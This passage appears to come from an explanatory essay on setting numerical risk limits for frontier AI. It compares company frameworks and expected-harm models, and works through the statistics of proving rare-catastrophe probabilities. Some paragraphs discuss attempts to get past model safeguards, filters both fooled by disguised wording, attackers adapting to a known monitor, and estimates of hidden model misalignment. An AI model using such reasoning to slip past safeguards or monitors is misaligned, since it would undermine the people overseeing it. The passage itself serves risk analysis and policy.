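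Neither SB 53 nor the EU code sets a probability threshold. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for violating it, but it does not set a shared limit. The EU code requires companies to model risks with "state of the art" methods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) points out that the code does not define these methods and that experts have not agreed on them.

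*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%. No company stated the risk it would accept as a combination of severity and probability, and none documented how it would choose such a limit. Some, including xAI and OpenAI, gave a severity but didn't say how probable such an event could be before it became unacceptable. xAI used a severity of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) used thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

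Stelling and colleagues did this work at SaferAI, which also promotes quantitative risk modelling, so the low scores partly reflect SaferAI's choice of standard. But anyone can check whether a framework contains a probability, and Anthropic's and Google's 2026 frameworks still set no numerical limit on any probability.

### Six steps to a number

Anterola and colleagues trace the use of expected harm in setting thresholds to Koessler and colleagues (2024). Expected harm is the average harm per year, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability. Koessler and colleagues recommended using such estimates to help set capability thresholds, but not as the sole basis for deciding whether to release a model.

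*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes how to estimate risk by multiplying how often someone starts a harmful sequence of events by the probability that the whole sequence succeeds and by the harm if it does. It illustrates the method's six steps with a ransomware example that uses invented numbers.

1. Choose a scenario, defined by an attacker, a target and a method. Here criminal gangs lock the files of small firms and demand payment.
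2. Break it into parts that someone can estimate. These are the number of gangs, the attempts each makes per year, the probability of success at each stage, and the damage per success.
3. Estimate the risk without AI. Suppose 100 gangs make 50 attempts each, or 5,000 in all. A gang can get in through a fake email (probability 0.2) or unpatched software (0.125), so it gets in with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.3. It then reaches the important files with probability 0.5 and locks them before anyone notices with probability 0.4. The whole sequence succeeds with probability 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.06. At $200,000 per success, the expected harm is 5,000 × 0.06 × $200,000, or $60 million a year.
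4. Choose an indicator of what an AI model can do, such as its score on a set of hacking tasks.
5. Ask experts how the parts would change if the gangs had a model with a given score. Suppose they expect 8,000 attempts and a success probability of 0.096. The expected harm rises to about $154 million, so AI adds about $94 million.
6. Replace each single number with a range, draw values from the ranges many thousands of times, and report the spread of the results.

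Expert judgement enters mainly in the third and fifth steps. To make up for the lack of data, Murray and colleagues use a structured procedure in which experts give a most likely value and a range. Few people know both AI and a particular kind of attack, so the researchers also try language models as additional estimators, after comparing the models' answers with those of human experts.

The last step, Monte Carlo simulation, can make the result look more reliable than it is. Suppose an expert estimates the number of attempts, the success probability and the damage, and is 90% confident that each estimate is within a factor of two of the true value. If the simulation draws the three values independently, the 90% range for yearly harm is about $46 million to $510 million. But an expert who overrates AI on one question may overrate it on all of them. If the three errors were perfectly correlated,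 the range would be about $19 million to $1.2 billion.

Drawing more samples cannot remove these doubts or account for a way into the network that nobody listed in the second step. The environment model here has to cover criminals, victims and defenders as well as the AI.

### A common minimum for all companies

Anterola and colleagues applied this approach to the published thresholds, looking for a minimum that every company could share. For cyberattacks, they propose requiring stronger safeguards for any model that can complete a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network using at most 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes). No model released before 2026 had done so. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then completed the attack in 2 of 10 runs, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in 6 of 10. OpenAI's framework required safeguards for GPT-5.5, but Anthropic's policy required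 none for Mythos Preview because the policy had no threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic may still have taken precautions.

Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of the Clopper–Pearson interval to be above zero, so that the verdict doesn't depend on one lucky run. This condition has no effect, because the lower end is above zero whenever at least one run succeeds. With 1 success in 10, it is about 0.25%. A dangerous model could also pass by luck, since a model with a true success rate of 5% would have a 60% chance of failing all ten runs. A larger token limit could change the verdict too, because success rates were still rising at 100 million tokens.

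Anterola and colleagues also estimate harm in dollars. Starting from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, they calculate that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion. To keep the increase below $1 billion, a company would have to reduce attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public release would give them. They state that most of the other numbers in this calculation are their own assumptions. They also assume that AI gives defenders no help.

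SB 53's $1 billion figure is for a single incident, while the $68 billion is a yearly total, about 73% of it from phishing and other common crimes. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and use the $1 billion only as a rough reference. It is a very low bar for a yearly total, since a 0.2% rise in cybercrime would add that much. Crossing it is therefore weak evidence of a catastrophic risk. Their proposed test does not depend on the dollar figures.

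For biological weapons, they found the evidence too thin to support a number. Sophisticated attacks are so rare that their yearly frequency is effectively zero, nobody has observed how often a complete attempt succeeds, and the casualties are hypothetical. Experts can estimate each of these quantities, but there is no record to check their estimates against. Existing tests mostly cover knowledge, where models already do very well, and are less informative about the physical and practical stages that now hold attackers back.

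In the most relevant trials, which come from Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 improved participants' scores for written protocols 1.82-fold and Opus 4.5 improved them 1.97-fold, just under Anthropic's preset threshold of a twofold increase. The samples were small and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 could easily be due to chance. Anterola and colleagues therefore describe what a future threshold should measure, but don't propose one that a regulator could apply today.

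For automated AI research, which has no precedent, one proposal is to limit how far AI progress may rise above its earlier trend. This avoids having to estimate harm.

### One in 10,000 per year

Suppose a regulator allowed each company at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that its models materially help to cause an incident with more than 50 deaths. (This limit is invented.) If ten companies each just met it, the probability of at least one such incident would be about 1 in 1,000 per year, or 1% over a decade.

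Even a clean operating record would be too short to show that a company meets this limit. The company would need almost 30,000 years without such an incident to show this at 95% confidence, by the arithmetic used for the lane-keeping robot. At the same confidence, three clean years show only that the annual probability is below 63%. Ten similar companies with three clean years each would lower that bound to 9.5%, if their models were equally safe and had not changed. Prior knowledge reduces the time needed, but by the Bayesian formula of Zhao and colleagues, an assessor who was already 90% sure that the risk was a hundred times below the limit would still need about 7,500 clean years to become 95% sure that it was below the limit.

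The company would have to break the probability into parts, as Murray and colleagues do. The numbers in this breakdown are again invented.

| Part | Value | Where the value could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts per year to use the models for such an attack | 2 | Police and intelligence records, the company's own monitoring |
| Probability that an attempt gets past the safeguards | 0.01 | Tests by people who try to break the safeguards |
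| Probability that the attack then succeeds | 0.005 | Expert judgement |

The product is 0.0001, exactly at the limit. Testing can directly support only the 0.01. The 0.005 is part of the environment model, and if its true value were 0.05, the risk would be 0.001, ten times the limit, however carefully the company had tested its safeguards. A proof under the guaranteed safe AI proposal would also need that value or a defensible upper bound on it.

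Even the 0.01 is hard to support, because attackers can keep trying. If 299 test attempts all fail to get past the safeguards, the testers can state with 95% confidence that a single attempt succeeds at most 1% of the time. But if each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 299 independent attempts has a 95% chance of getting through at least once. To reduce that chance to 1%, the company would need safeguards that fail in only about 1 in 30,000 attempts, and showing this with the same confidence would take almost 90,000 tests in which no attack succeeds. Attackers also choose their methods after studying the safeguards, so the tests are not a random sample of what they will do. If one attacker publishes a successful method, the number of serious attempts could also rise.

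Calibration has a similar limit, because conformal prediction would need at least 9,999 comparable recorded years to support a miss probability of 1 in 10,000. It could help with a smaller part of the problem, such as setting the alarm threshold on a monitor that looks for attacks in progress. With recordings of about 20 attacks, a company could keep the chance of missing an attack to at most 5%, as Luo and colleagues did for dangerous driving. That guarantee would hold only while new attackers behaved like the recorded ones, and anyone who knew about the monitor would have a reason to behave differently.

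Each new model also brings new uncertainty. Suppose a company releases six models a year, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious weakness that nobody finds before release. If such a weakness gave a 5% chance of catastrophe before the next release, the weaknesses alone would contribute

6 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.0003

or three times the limit. Waymo's school-bus defect arrived in this way, with a software update.

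Safeguards can fail together. The 0.01 might come from multiplying the miss rates of two filters that each miss 10% of dangerous requests. If the same disguised wording fooled both, and the second missed half of what got past the first, the combined miss rate would be 0.05 and the total risk would be five times the limit. Testing both filters together could reveal this if the testers tried that kind of disguise. The breakdown might also omit an important route to catastrophe. If there is a 1% chance that it does, and the yearly risk in that case is 5%, the formula of Ord and colleagues adds another 0.0005.

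### Where the comparison with cars breaks down

Waymo could compare its cars with human drivers because police had recorded thousands of serious crashes on similar streets. For frontier AI, some comparable data exist on ordinary cybercrime, but none on AI-assisted biological attacks or loss of control of a model. Near misses are also harder to interpret for AI than for cars. An engineer can estimate how often a car that passes a stopped school bus would hit a child, but nobody knows what share of blocked requests about pathogens would have led to an attack.

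A driverless car has an operational design domain, and its operator can shrink it, as Waymo did when it stopped driving on freeways. A general-purpose model has no such boundary, since users bring it new tasks and connect it to new tools every day. Jackson and colleagues' workshop paper gives this as a main reason why frontier AI is a poor fit for risk methods from nuclear power and aerospace, industries that can specify most ways of failing in advance. A company can still create a partial boundary by giving only vetted users access to a dangerous capability, but not after it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model).

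Car makers can also learn from accidents. Uber, Cruise and Waymo all changed their software after incidents that harmed at most a few people. Stelling and colleagues point out that some harms from frontier AI could be irreversible or global, so a company could not wait until the first such failure to correct its risk estimate. This makes an advance estimate more valuable, but the lack of past failures also makes it less reliable.

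### For and against a numerical limit

People who favor quantitative thresholds accept that the numbers will be uncertain. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, argue that thresholds should be quantitative so that we can tell when we are approaching them. Murray and colleagues add that numbers show where experts disagree and can be proved wrong. If a risk model predicts that AI will increase cybercrime losses tenfold and losses stay flat, someone can look for the mistake, whereas a prediction of a "significant" increase is much harder to refute.

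Verbal estimates of likelihood are also hard to combine. The section headings of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describe severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour as "very unlikely", and support this with four claims that it is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Four weak reasons can together provide strong support if they are independent, but much weaker support if they share a flaw. A reader could check whether the four claims justify "very unlikely" if the report gave probabilities and stated an assumption about how the claims are related.

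The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes a related complaint about OpenAI's thresholds, that it is very unclear how much assurance about safeguards would be enough.

The argument against using numbers is that they can hide guesses. In the example above, the company could comply comfortably by changing 0.005 to 0.002, and no outsider could show that the new value was wrong. A regulator might then treat the result as a measurement. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a field without a stable scientific consensus, so experts probably would not agree on such values. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and asks for strong arguments instead. Other people can at least repeat the result of a capability test.

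In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of dice with a fixed probability of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and governments do. This is a good reason to state the safeguards and conditions of use along with any number, but it does not rule out estimating the risk under those conditions.

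Capability thresholds avoid many of the guesses but need judgement too. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic announced in a securities filing in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, basing this on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had published an assessment that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Both can be true, but an outsider would struggle to predict either from the policy. METR's reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

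A capability threshold also depends on an unstated judgement about probability. Anyone who requires extra safeguards only for models that can complete a 32-step attack has judged the risk from weaker models acceptable. Writing down an estimate of that risk would let others question the decision.

Supporters of numerical limits often cite aviation's one-in-a-billion figure, but the FAA combines that number with design rules and checks on how engineers develop software. The closest equivalent for frontier AI would combine capability thresholds and safety margins with numbers for the parts people can test. Stelling and colleagues found that no company had set a measurable limit on how often its safeguards may fail, such as in fewer than 1% of attempts to get around them. An outside team could check that limit with 299 attempts, at least for the kinds of attack it knew how to make.
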